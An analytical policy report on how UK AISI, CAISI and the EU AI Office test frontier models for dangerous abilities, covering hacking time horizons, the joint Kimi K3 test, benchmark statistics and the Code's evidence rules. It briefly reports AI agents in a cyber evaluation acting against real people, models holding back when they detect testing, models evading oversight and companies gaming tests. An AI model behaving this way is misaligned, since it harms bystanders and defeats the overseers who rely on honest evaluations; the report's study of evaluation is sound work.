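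UK AISI has had to change both what it tests and how. In August, it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests in response, changed their design and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

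### Measuring how fast abilities grow

An institute that tests many models over several years can also estimate how quickly an ability is growing. UK AISI does this for hacking by estimating models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 16 minutes with 80% reliability.

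In November 2025, the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months. The difference is large. From a start of 16 minutes, a year of growth leads to

- 16 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 45 minutes if the horizon doubles every 8 months
- 16 × 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 94 minutes if it doubles every 4.7 months.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review of the public evidence, notes that some people had also said GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. UK AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of faster growth. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could show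 that its abilities exceeded their range, but not by how much.

To keep the comparison fair over time, the institute gives every model the same simple software tools and only 2.5 million tokens per task. It knows that this understates what recent models can do, since they benefit most from larger budgets. The low budget is sensible for measuring a trend, because with a generous one the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. But it could be a serious defect if the results were the main evidence in a company's full assessment. Appendix 3 of the Code requires testers to match what a likely attacker could do, and an attacker has no reason to keep to the institute's limit.

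Another AISI study compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use this figure to plan. If a closed model with strong safeguards develops a worrying skill in January, people may be able to download a model with a similar skill by the summer. The AI Office could decide whether a provider had met its duties without this information.

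### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI gets access to closed models through agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. When it announced the new agreements, NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. The centre tests models before and after release. Experts from other parts of the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST expects the work to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so developers decide for themselves what to do about any weaknesses they learn of.

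Developers often reduce the safeguards on the models they supply to testers, which can greatly change the scores. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but its safeguards block 50 of the 100, including 30 it could have solved. Testers would record a score of 30% on the public version. That score is useful for judging the safeguards, but someone who got around them could use the model to solve all 60 tasks.

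CAISI does not need an agreement to test an open-weight model, because it can download the model and run it on its own servers. It has published a series of evaluations of Chinese models tested this way. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports one of them, and another covers Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025. The argument that a tester without legal powers wins more cooperation hardly applies to open-weight models.

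### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI together tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3. Moonshot released it on 16 July and planned to make it available for download by 27 July. CAISI (2026) published the first results on 23 July, so that governments and companies had some idea of the model's hacking ability before anyone could download it. The two institutes mainly wanted to know how it compared with the best American models and with GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model for hacking.

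The testers used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model has to build an attack, and it earns credit for each milestone it reaches on the way to running its own code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the final milestone, while the leading models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

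In the second test, The Last Ones, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average with a limit of 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models had reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers therefore concluded that it could attack a small and weakly defended network on its own, as UK AISI had concluded about Mythos Preview three months before. Kimi K3's average was well below the leaders', but anyone would soon be able to download the model.

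The developers of the American models had turned off the safeguards around them for the comparison. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals are unlikely to explain why it did worse. CAISI called the assessment preliminary, partly because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the two institutes could run. CAISI based its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, and the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models.

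CAISI puts different models on one scale using a method based on item response theory, which comes from educational testing. The method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, so CAISI can compare models that took partly different tests. A gain of 400 points on this scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task (odds of 1 to 1) would have about a 91% chance (odds of 10 to 1) after that gain.

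### Why CAISI writes its own tasks

Two weeks before the Kimi K3 results, CAISI published a longer study of GLM-5.2, a model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai had said the model's coding ability was roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the models on a public benchmark and on PortBench, a private one that CAISI wrote. In PortBench, a model rewrites a working program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works.

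| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% |

GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on CAISI's private benchmark than even the older Opus 4.6. This suggests that the standard tests overstated the model's ability, perhaps because its training data included some of their problems or similar ones. It does not prove that Z.ai's statement was false, because Z.ai was referring to tests other than CAISI's.

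In the same study, GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious questions about hacking that CAISI's testers asked, but it never refused when they gave it ten ExploitBench tasks to work on as an agent. An evaluator who had used only the questions would have concluded that the model's safeguards were fairly good. CAISI concluded that they do not fully prevent help with hacking when a request has no openly malicious purpose.

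### The objection that this testing gives no assurance

Critics object that this work gives the public no assurance. Methods are not standardised, so nobody can rely on a good result, and companies do not have to act on a bad one. In the US, however, the government began to attach consequences to testing in 2026.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made much of this case early. Its *Under the radar?* (2024) examined evaluations as the EU, Britain and the United States were starting to write them into their regulatory plans. According to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, it found that developers could game methods such as benchmarks and red-teaming, and that laboratory tests gave an incomplete picture. The institute's associate director, Andrew Strait, warned policymakers against basing decisions on evaluations alone. UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace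 Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI* reported that the institute's proposed remedies included certification schemes to support outside evaluators and possibly a power for regulators to block the release of models that appear unsafe.

Two years later, in July, the same body praised UK AISI's technical ability but argued that the institute depended on companies' goodwill and had no connection to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The body called for a dedicated British regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when someone identified a harm.

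Companies have also complained about the lack of standardisation. Raconteur reports, without quoting either company, that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to UK AISI but objected again that its methods differ from CAISI's. The joint test of Kimi K3 partly answers this objection, since the two institutes ran the same tests on the same model and published one set of results.

Even so, CAISI's own figures support the critics on this point. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's study and 24% in the joint assessment later that month. In CAISI's study, the model's scores on mathematics benchmarks were also 5–10% lower when testers left out the instructions that Z.ai recommends. Differences of this size hardly matter when judging whether GLM-5.2 is far behind the best American models, but they would matter a great deal to a company whose safety plan set a limit at 23%.

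The institutes can reply that they never claimed to certify safety. UK AISI ruled that out when it was founded, and in 2024 it added that its evaluations were not comprehensive. CAISI presented its Kimi K3 findings as preliminary, from a small set of benchmarks. Their caution is well founded, because a test that finds a dangerous ability is much stronger evidence than one that doesn't. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April, which proved that a model could do it. It failed on Cooling Tower, but that showed only that this version had failed with this budget.

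A bad result can also prompt action. On the day UK AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Zorz reports that the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. According to Constantin, the results also supported OpenAI's decision to place both models in its "Critical" category for hacking ability. An independent check like this makes it harder for a company to understate what its model can do.

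But the people who act on such warnings are mostly the potential victims, who can improve their defences, and the developer, if it chooses to. The institutes' reply addresses the charge that they promise too much, but not the Ada Lovelace Institute's more recent complaint, which concerns the powers Britain lacks rather than how UK AISI tests. If UK AISI found a serious danger in an unreleased model and the company disagreed, it could advise against the release but could not prevent it.

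## The case for one shared method, and the case for keeping two

The AI Office has legal powers but little experience of testing models. UK AISI and CAISI have tested many models but cannot order a company to change one. If all three tested in the same way, the AI Office could draw on the institutes' skill when making decisions. But using the institutes' tests for legal purposes might make them less useful for research.

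Governments could share some of a testing method without sharing all of it, because a method has five parts:

- tasks, such as the 200 virology questions or a simulated network to attack
- elicitation, meaning the instructions, tools and computing time that testers give the model
- statistics, including the number of questions, the number of repeat runs and the margin of error
- documentation, meaning what testers record and report
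- a decision rule, which links results to actions, such as adding safeguards to any model that scores above 65%

### Why share a common core?

Measurement errors affect research and compliance testing alike. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute on the industry ministry (ISED) website, gives an example. One model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 87. The 95% confidence interval for the first score runs from about 74% to 89%, so the second model may be no better than the first. A researcher who reported that the second model was better would be making the same mistake as a regulator who acted on the difference.

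ISED therefore proposes reporting principles for all evaluators, including companies, government agencies and independent researchers. Evaluators should state the test's purpose and method, the model's settings, the uncertainty in the result and any conflict of interest. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly offers one way of describing evaluations that public bodies can use for audits and researchers can use for analysis.

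Statistics are the easiest part to share. To estimate a model's wider accuracy, beyond the questions in the test, NIST uses a generalised linear mixed model, which in its simplest form is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d,

where p is the probability of a right answer, a is the model's ability and d is the difficulty of the question. The method treats the questions' difficulties as a random sample from a wider range. NIST tried it on 22 leading models and three benchmarks, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. It also estimates how hard each question is, which can help testers understand what a benchmark measures, as NIST explains. CAISI could use this method to compare two models, and the AI Office could use it to check a company's margin of error.

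Supporters of a common core also want to spare companies from producing the same evidence several times. In the Tech Policy Press article *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, Christoph (2026) argues that regulators elsewhere should be able to use evidence prepared for the AI Office. Every Model Report would include a standard summary listing the model version, the testers' access, their elicitation methods, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could use the summary to decide whether the testing met its own standard. If each country designed its own template, a company might have to prepare five different packages.

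Christoph doesn't want everyone to run the same tests, because different methods can find different risks. Under the proposal, countries would agree only on the minimum contents of a report, and each would decide for itself how safe a model must be. Christoph expects companies to adopt the EU's format worldwide if that costs less than preparing separate evidence for each country, but accepts that countries with their own AI industries may prefer their own systems.

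The argument against duplication is stronger for paperwork than for testing. Filling in a second form about the same test adds no information, but a second team that repeats the test can find out whether the result is reproducible. It may also find a better way to elicit the model's abilities, which is how a regulator would discover that a company had unintentionally underestimated them. But repeating a test takes evaluators' time as well as money. Christoph notes that there are few qualified evaluators, so a team that repeats one company's test is unavailable to examine another company's model.

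Supporters of a shared method can add that the Code already combines the two kinds of testing, since Measure 3.2 calls for companies to run both rigorous and open-ended evaluations. This shows that one organisation can do both for the same model, but not that it should use one method for both. A company could give its rigorous tests a fixed set of tasks and a large sample, and let its open-ended testers try whatever they like.

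### What governments have already agreed

The EU belongs to the International Network alongside Britain and the United States, so a regulator and two research-oriented bodies have already agreed on some practices. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight areas of consensus. Among other things, evaluators should:

- specify what they are evaluating for before they begin
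- report enough for others to replicate the results
- decide whether they want to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use
- check their results for errors, for instance by reading transcripts
- give estimates of uncertainty

The members left five questions open, including what information evaluators should share and how flexible a report template should be. The template question matters for Christoph's proposal because a very flexible template might leave out the details that a foreign regulator needs.

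In July 2026, the Network (NAAIMES) published more detailed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It cites the Code's requirements for validity and reproducibility, and builds on NIST AI 800-2, the voluntary American guidance on choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST describes the practices in AI 800-2 as preliminary. It published the document as a draft in January 2026, and the Network's guidance still linked to that draft in July.

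NAAIMES distinguishes how testers score answers from how they obtain them. Scoring should always be the same for every model in a comparison. Instructions and settings may differ, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another and hide what it can do. How far testers should standardise instructions and settings depends on what they want to learn.

The guidance also tells testers not to tune their instructions on the questions they will use for the final score, because they might choose instructions that happen to work well on those particular questions. As a starting point, it suggests using a few questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. The testers in the virology example might use 4 questions to explore, 146 to tune and 50 for the final test.

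This split removes one source of error but increases sampling error. If the model gets 35 of the 50 final questions right, its score is still 70%, but the 95% confidence interval widens from roughly 64–76% to roughly 57–83%. A research institute could still conclude that the model was much better than an earlier one that scored 45%, but a regulator could not tell whether the model was above the company's 65% threshold and would want a much larger set of questions. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that testers with a very large set can use a smaller share of it for tuning.

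The advice on records suits both purposes better. Testers should number each version of an evaluation, keep the model's full inputs and outputs, and label every run as debugging, development or final. Researchers could later use these records to study a new question, and the AI Office could use them to respond to a company that challenged its result.

The agreement has two large gaps. The guidance leaves out red-teaming, human uplift studies, tests of AI agents and tests of models' tendencies, which include many of the most important tests for systemic risk. UK AISI's cyber ranges, for example, test agents. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it doesn't help with the decision rule.

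Governments are working on the first of these gaps. NIST is consulting on its draft guidance for uplift studies, and the AI Security Institute reports that the Network will give particular attention to agents in its next practices. The Network's members have some shared experience of testing agents. According to the European Commission, the AI Office contributed to the Network's third joint testing exercise, which examined agents for cybersecurity risks, fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

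### Why keep them apart?

Opponents of a single method can also cite the Network's guidance. According to NAAIMES, the purpose of an evaluation "shapes every decision that follows", including the choice of benchmark, the scoring and the report. If so, regulators and researchers could follow the same guidance carefully and still end up with different tests.

Opponents of a shared method worry that companies will game a test that carries legal weight. Suppose the EU required extra safeguards for every model that scored above 65% on the virology questions. Companies would have a reason to train their models to do badly on those questions, or on similar ones, without making the models less dangerous in the hands of a skilled user. If UK AISI used the same questions to track models' abilities over time, its figures would also become misleading, even though it attached no penalty to them. Separate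 questions would protect the research from this.

ISED gives a milder version of this warning. It supports greater alignment between evaluators to make results easier to compare, but says that overly rigid approaches may encourage gaming or limit innovation. Its post is about reporting, where gaming might mean filling in a whole template without disclosing a test's main weakness. A rigid set of tasks seems more dangerous, because a company can train a model on those tasks.

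Regulators and researchers also differ in how long they need their tests to last. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, proposes using safety benchmarks and capability measures together to identify systemic risks in general-purpose models. It would reserve the most rigorous and costly safety evaluations for some models. If the benchmarks changed every few weeks, companies could not plan for the evaluations they might face, and competitors might face different ones.

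Researchers, by contrast, often have to replace a benchmark because it is "saturated", meaning that the best models all score too highly for it to distinguish between them. UK AISI's older cyber ranges were becoming saturated when the institute built Zero Energy. A regulator that had written one of those ranges into its rules would have had to keep using it or change the rules.

This difference is smaller than it first appears, because good research also needs fixed criteria while a test is under way. The NAAIMES guidance describes preregistration as best practice, with researchers agreeing on their objectives and approach before they collect data. A research institute can abandon the test afterwards, whereas a regulator would have to give companies notice and treat earlier cases consistently. Both bodies could therefore use the same test for a time if the regulator had a procedure for retiring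 it.

The EU law principle of proportionality also requires the regulator to match its demands to its aims, so it cannot keep asking a company for tests just because the results would be interesting. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) introduces a paper in which AI Office staff worked with the Joint Research Centre on how evaluations can provide meaningful information about risks without placing an excessive burden on companies. A research institute that pays for its own testers and computing time can explore an unlikely danger without justifying the expense to a company.

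The AI Office is already commissioning tests for its own purposes. Technopolis Group announces in *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* that it will develop models of risk and "tailored evaluations" to support enforcement of the AI Act. This suggests that the office doesn't expect existing tests to meet all its needs. But research institutes could later use the same evaluations, so it doesn't settle whether compliance testing and research need separate methods.

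Finally, companies may share less with a testing body that reports to an enforcer. If UK AISI sent every result straight to the AI Office, a company's lawyers might limit the institute's access or insist on approving each test. This is an argument against sharing results, and the two bodies could still use the same questions and statistical methods without exchanging any company's scores.

### The Oxford brief: share by activity

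Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, a policy brief from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose choosing the relationship separately for each activity. They wrote in March 2025, when UK AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had not yet carried out any technical evaluations. They describe four levels of engagement between the two bodies:

| Level | What it means | When it fits | Example in testing |
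|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Staff work together on a common problem | The information is not very sensitive, and the problem is urgent or too large for one body | Test released models jointly |
| Coordination | Each body adapts its work to the other's | Security risks are low and the bodies have complementary skills | Agree who evaluates which systems |
| Communication | Each informs the other without expecting it to change anything | Both benefit from shared knowledge | Share evaluation tools |
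| Separation | Each works alone | The information is sensitive, priorities differ, or joint work costs more than it is worth | Run tests that need sensitive information or access |

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that UK AISI and the AI Office divide much of the work on evaluations. UK AISI might lead research into new methods and the most advanced abilities, while the AI Office focused on standardising evaluations and fitting them into regulation. A test could then begin as research and become part of compliance once testers understood it well. The two bodies could jointly study how to measure a risk, but each would set its own risk threshold according to its priorities and tolerance.

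The brief comes close to arguing that companies will share less with an enforcer when it reminds readers that UK AISI handles companies' proprietary information and that the AI Office is a regulator. But its main reason for keeping sensitive tests separate is that information is more likely to leak when more people have it.

Some duplication is also valuable, according to the brief. Where a method is uncertain, the two bodies could interpret the same evaluation separately and compare their conclusions. If UK AISI attributed a model's failure to a lack of ability and the AI Office attributed it to poor elicitation, both would know from the disagreement what to test next.

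One weakness of this design is that the two bodies would share the least about tests that need sensitive information or deep access to a model. These tests are often done before release, when the Code requires a company's full assessment, and they are where the AI Office has the most to learn from UK AISI's experience. The two bodies could reduce the problem by sharing the general method without the company's data. The brief allows for this by recommending cooperation on the less sensitive parts of such evaluations.

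### METR's sample: separate standards in one document

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, separated the two kinds of testing within a sample safety plan for a single imaginary developer. It based the plan, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, mainly on the third draft of the Code. One part sets standards for rigorous evaluations, including enough statistical power, clean test data and strong elicitation. Another covers open-ended red-teaming and exploratory research, including the development of new methods.

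Under METR's sample, the company may use a lower standard of rigour for exploratory evaluations on four conditions:

1. It clearly marks them as preliminary.
2. It doesn't rely on them alone to decide whether a risk is acceptable.
3. It uses what it finds to inform more rigorous tests.
4. It documents their limitations in its Model Report.

Suppose a company's tester finds, after only ten virology questions, that a notes file helps the model. Ten questions are too few to show how much it helps, but the tester can record the finding at once, and the company can then run the full evaluation with the file. If the model had done badly on all ten questions, the company could not have called the risk acceptable based on that result alone.

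The sample uses two standards of evidence, which lets testers explore without weakening the evidence for the company's final decision. But it does little to protect candour. The company must include exploratory results in its Model Report along with the others, so its testers know that the AI Office may read about anything odd they find.

METR later rewrote the sample to follow the final Code. The August and November versions of the revised *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) no longer have a separate part for exploratory research. The August version includes open-ended testing in its general approach to evaluation, much as Measure 3.2 does. The change is poor evidence that the separation failed, because METR wrote the samples to reflect the rules and says they don't necessarily represent its own view of an ideal framework.

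### Which parts would each side share?

Dividing the method into parts shows that the two views overlap. The table gives a strong version of each.

| Part of the method | Shared core | Separate methods |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Regulators and researchers use many of the same tests | Each has its own tests, so that pressure on one set does not spoil the other |
| Elicitation | Everyone meets a common minimum and adds more where the purpose requires it | The regulator sets a stable standard, and researchers try anything useful |
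| Statistics | Everyone uses the same methods | Everyone can use the same methods |
| Documentation | Everyone uses a common format that other bodies can read | Formats may be similar, but research results do not automatically go to the regulator |
| Decision rule | Each body sets its own | Each body sets its own |

Neither side needs a common decision rule. Christoph's proposal and the Oxford brief both let countries decide how much risk to accept, and a research institute may not need a threshold at all.

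Evaluators who agree on the statistics can still calculate different results from the same runs, so they need to choose the figure that fits their purpose. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts at a cyberattack. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The 30% average is useful for comparing the model with an earlier one, but the 97% figure matters more for judging the danger from an attacker who can keep trying.

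METR's August sample shows how a research measure might be used in a compliance decision. One of its risk tiers for hacking begins when a model can solve, with 50% reliability, challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. This is a time horizon, like those that UK AISI estimates. A company that adopted this kind of threshold could not simply copy UK AISI's figures, because they use 80% reliability, a deliberately small budget and very few long tasks. It would need more long tasks and stronger elicitation to say with confidence that its model was below the threshold.

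The choice between the two views therefore turns on four points:

- strength of evidence: how sure testers must be before somebody acts on a result
- stability of tests: how long a test should stay the same
- disclosure: who may see the tests and the results
- legal consequences: whether the power to punish a company improves the testing or makes it worse

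## How strong must the evidence be?

A researcher can report a score of 70% on the virology questions, give or take six points, as a complete result. A regulator has to decide whether the model is above the company's 65% tier, and because the range extends down to 64%, the regulator also needs a rule for turning the range into a yes or a no.

### From an estimate to a finding

Any such rule will sometimes be wrong, either because it flags a model below the tier or because it misses one above it. With a test of fixed size, making one of these errors rarer makes the other more common. Someone therefore has to decide how often each error is tolerable and which side should lose when the evidence is unclear.

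The company's tier depends on what the model can do, and a score on 200 questions is only evidence of that. If the model's true accuracy were exactly 65%, the standard error of its score would be √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200), or about 3.4 points. If the regulator accepts a 5% risk of error, a score would therefore have to reach about 71% to show that the model is above the tier, or fall to about 59% to show that it is below. Between those scores, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. A company whose model scores 70% can leave out the extra safeguards if the regulator must prove that the model is above the tier, but even a score of 60% isn't low enough if the company must prove that its model is below.

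Under the Code, doubt counts against the company before release. Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The signatory must also leave a safety margin that allows for poor elicitation and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. In a case that may end in a fine, however, the Commission has to establish the infringement, so doubt is likely to help the company. The AI Office might be unable to prove that a model with a score of 70% was above the tier, but still be able to show that the company had left no safety margin.

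The Code requires companies to decide whether risks are acceptable and, under Measure 3.4, to estimate how probable and how severe each harm is, in numbers or in words such as "moderate" or "unlikely". A company can therefore call a harm "unlikely" and judge the risk "acceptable" without stating whether "unlikely" means one chance in ten or one in ten thousand. A researcher could publish the word and explain the reasoning behind it, but a regulator comparing two companies would need to know whether they meant the same thing by it.

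Researchers are moving away from yes-or-no results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends estimating the size of an effect and grading the evidence. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software package for analysing evaluations, puts confidence intervals ahead of significance tests. Research standards can still be strict. For causal claims that nobody has shown before, the guidelines on trials set the accepted risk of a false positive at 0.5%, a tenth of the customary 5%.

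### What the Code accepts as proof of a good test

The Code's glossary gives examples of how a company may show that its evaluations are valid. Besides large samples, clean test data and repeated runs, its examples for internal validity include

- measuring statistical significance and statistical power, which is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size
- controlling for other factors that could explain the result
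- varying the strength of the instructions and of the safeguards
- reading the model's outputs in detail
- preventing bias among human graders, for instance by hiding which model wrote an answer, or reporting how often the graders agree
- measuring or reducing the model's ability to evade oversight.

To show external validity, a company may also document how varied its test environments are.

The glossary text that Zacherl reproduces sets no minimum sample size, significance level or minimum statistical power. A company could report that its test had a 30% chance of detecting a dangerous improvement and truthfully state that it had measured statistical power. There is a good reason to leave these numbers out, because a minimum that suited a set of questions would make no sense for a trial with 40 novices or a week of red-teaming. But without them, the AI Office has to argue in each case that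 a sample was too small.

Another part of the AI Act raises a similar problem. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as some medical tools, to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) finds no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or court decision that clarifies the phrase, and warns that companies may resort to superficial tests.

Better reporting would at least let the office see what a test could have detected. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format in which evaluators state how they chose the sample size, what the smallest detectable effect was, and whether they can justify their significance level. They would also state how they dealt with multiple comparisons, a problem that affects one of the Code's rules.

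### A worked example: "similarly safe or safer"

Under Appendix 2.2, a company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The reference model must have had a full assessment under the Code or been on the market before the Code was published. The company must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If the new model qualifies, the company doesn't have to use independent external evaluators or publish a summary of its Model Report.

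To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions. The company must foresee no materially different way for the model to cause the harm. No known differences or other reasonable grounds may suggest a material increase in risk. The model's scores on the relevant benchmarks must all be lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".

The condition about scores is harder to apply than it sounds. Take six benchmarks of 200 questions each, and two models that are equally able and score about 60% on all of them. The standard error of the difference between their scores on one benchmark is

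√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 4.9 percentage points.

If the company allows no margin, the new model has about a 50% chance of passing each benchmark, as with a coin toss. It has to pass all six, and the chance of that is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. Allowing a margin helps a great deal:

| Margin allowed | Chance of passing one benchmark | Chance of passing all six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.6% |
| One standard error (4.9 points) | 84% | 35% |
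| Two standard errors (9.8 points) | 98% | 87% |

The wide margin is fair to equally able models, but it also lets more able ones pass. With a margin of two standard errors, a new model that is truly 4.9 points better on every benchmark still passes all six about 35% of the time. A company would also struggle to call a margin of almost ten points "negligible".

Larger tests would help, but they would have to be much larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap on one benchmark, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the company would need

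(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 1,190 questions for each model.

With 200 questions, it would detect the gap only about 27% of the time.

These figures assume that the questions, the two models' results and the six benchmarks are independent. They also use the normal approximation and ignore exact ties; counting ties would raise the 1.6% to about 2%. In practice, both models usually answer the same questions, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends comparing them question by question because their shared noise cancels out. If the two models' answers had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall from 4.9 points to about 3.5, and the company would need about half as many questions. This wouldn't fix the problem with a rule that has no margin, because an equally able model would still have about a 50% chance of passing each benchmark.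 A fault that affected all six tests, such as poor instructions for the new model, would make the results rise or fall together, so the chance of passing all six could be much higher than 1.6%.

Two clauses in the appendix seem to affect the comparison in opposite ways. A company may disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially increase the risk, which makes it easier to qualify. It must also allow for measurement errors with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", which presumably makes it harder. The Code doesn't explain how to combine the two, so one company could let a model score five points more than the reference model while another required it to score five points less.

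### Who should lose when a test is too small?

If companies can set the margin in standard errors, they can widen it by using a smaller test. If a company uses 50 questions per benchmark instead of 200, the standard error doubles to 9.8 points. The model that is truly 4.9 points better then passes all six benchmarks about 66% of the time, up from 35%, so the company is more likely to avoid outside evaluators even though it has learned less about its model.

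Drug trials usually work the other way round, because a company that wants approval for a medicine has to show that the medicine works. If its trial is too small, an effective medicine may fail. *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes* (2026) describes low statistical power in drug trials as a risk for the sponsor.

The AI Office could get the same effect by reversing what the company has to show. It would decide how large a rise in score is harmless, say 5 points, and the company would have to show, with a 5% risk of error, that the true rise on each benchmark was smaller. A company with too few questions would usually fail, even if its model was no more able than the reference model. On the same assumptions as before, each benchmark would need about 2,270 questions for an equally able model to pass all six 80% of the time. Running that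 many automated questions is practical, but finding experts to write 2,270 good ones about virology would be difficult. The AI Office might prefer to accept fewer questions and require more external testing in doubtful cases.

### Why failing a test doesn't prove inability

Adding questions reduces random error, but it does not correct for techniques the testers never tried. If the virology model scores 60% without a notes file and 70% with one, a 2,000-question test without the file will measure the lower score precisely but still underestimate what the model can do.

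A dangerous model can fail every attempt in a short test by chance alone. If a model fails a simulated cyberattack in all ten of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. A model that succeeded 5% of the time would fail all ten attempts in about 60% of such tests, but an attacker who could use it to try 50 times would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

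That calculation covers only attempts made in the same way. Better instructions, tools or training might raise the success rate, and the testers cannot calculate by how much. The model may also hold back if it detects that testers are evaluating it. And a failure can become outdated quickly, as Claude Mythos Preview's failure on the Cooling Tower range did within weeks.

A single success can therefore disprove a company's claim that its model lacks an ability, but no number of failed attempts can prove that claim. A legal finding of acceptable risk has to rest on a narrower statement that the company can defend, such as "testers with these skills, tools and budget could not get this version to complete the attack, and the attackers in our scenario are unlikely to do better." The AI Office can check each part of that statement, and the safety margin has to cover what remains unknown. The office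 then has to decide whether the company searched well enough, which it can do without knowing everything the model can do.

Such a finding should also have an expiry date or conditions under which it lapses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audit findings include their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key one stops being true, because a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. For example, if a company found a risk acceptable for a model without internet access, the finding would lapse when the company connected the model to the internet.

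Judging a company's search requires details that companies don't always publish. The Future of Life Institute compared the elicitation methods that eight developers had reported for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the requirements of Appendix 3. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their methods. For example, Anthropic reported results from five attempts per question in one virology test, and Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI listed some techniques but didn't specify which evaluations it had used them in. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. These five may have done such work without reporting it, and the AI Office can ask for unpublished details, but an outside reader could not tell from a low score how hard the company's testers had tried.

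The office also has to decide how far to trust what companies tell it. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible. No company could meet a law that required that degree of certainty before a release. The office can reasonably accept less, as long as it doesn't claim more certainty in its findings than the evidence supports.

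A finding of acceptable risk usually depends on safeguards as well, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that evidence on how well risk management practices work in the real world "remains limited".

### Do the benchmarks cover the right risks?

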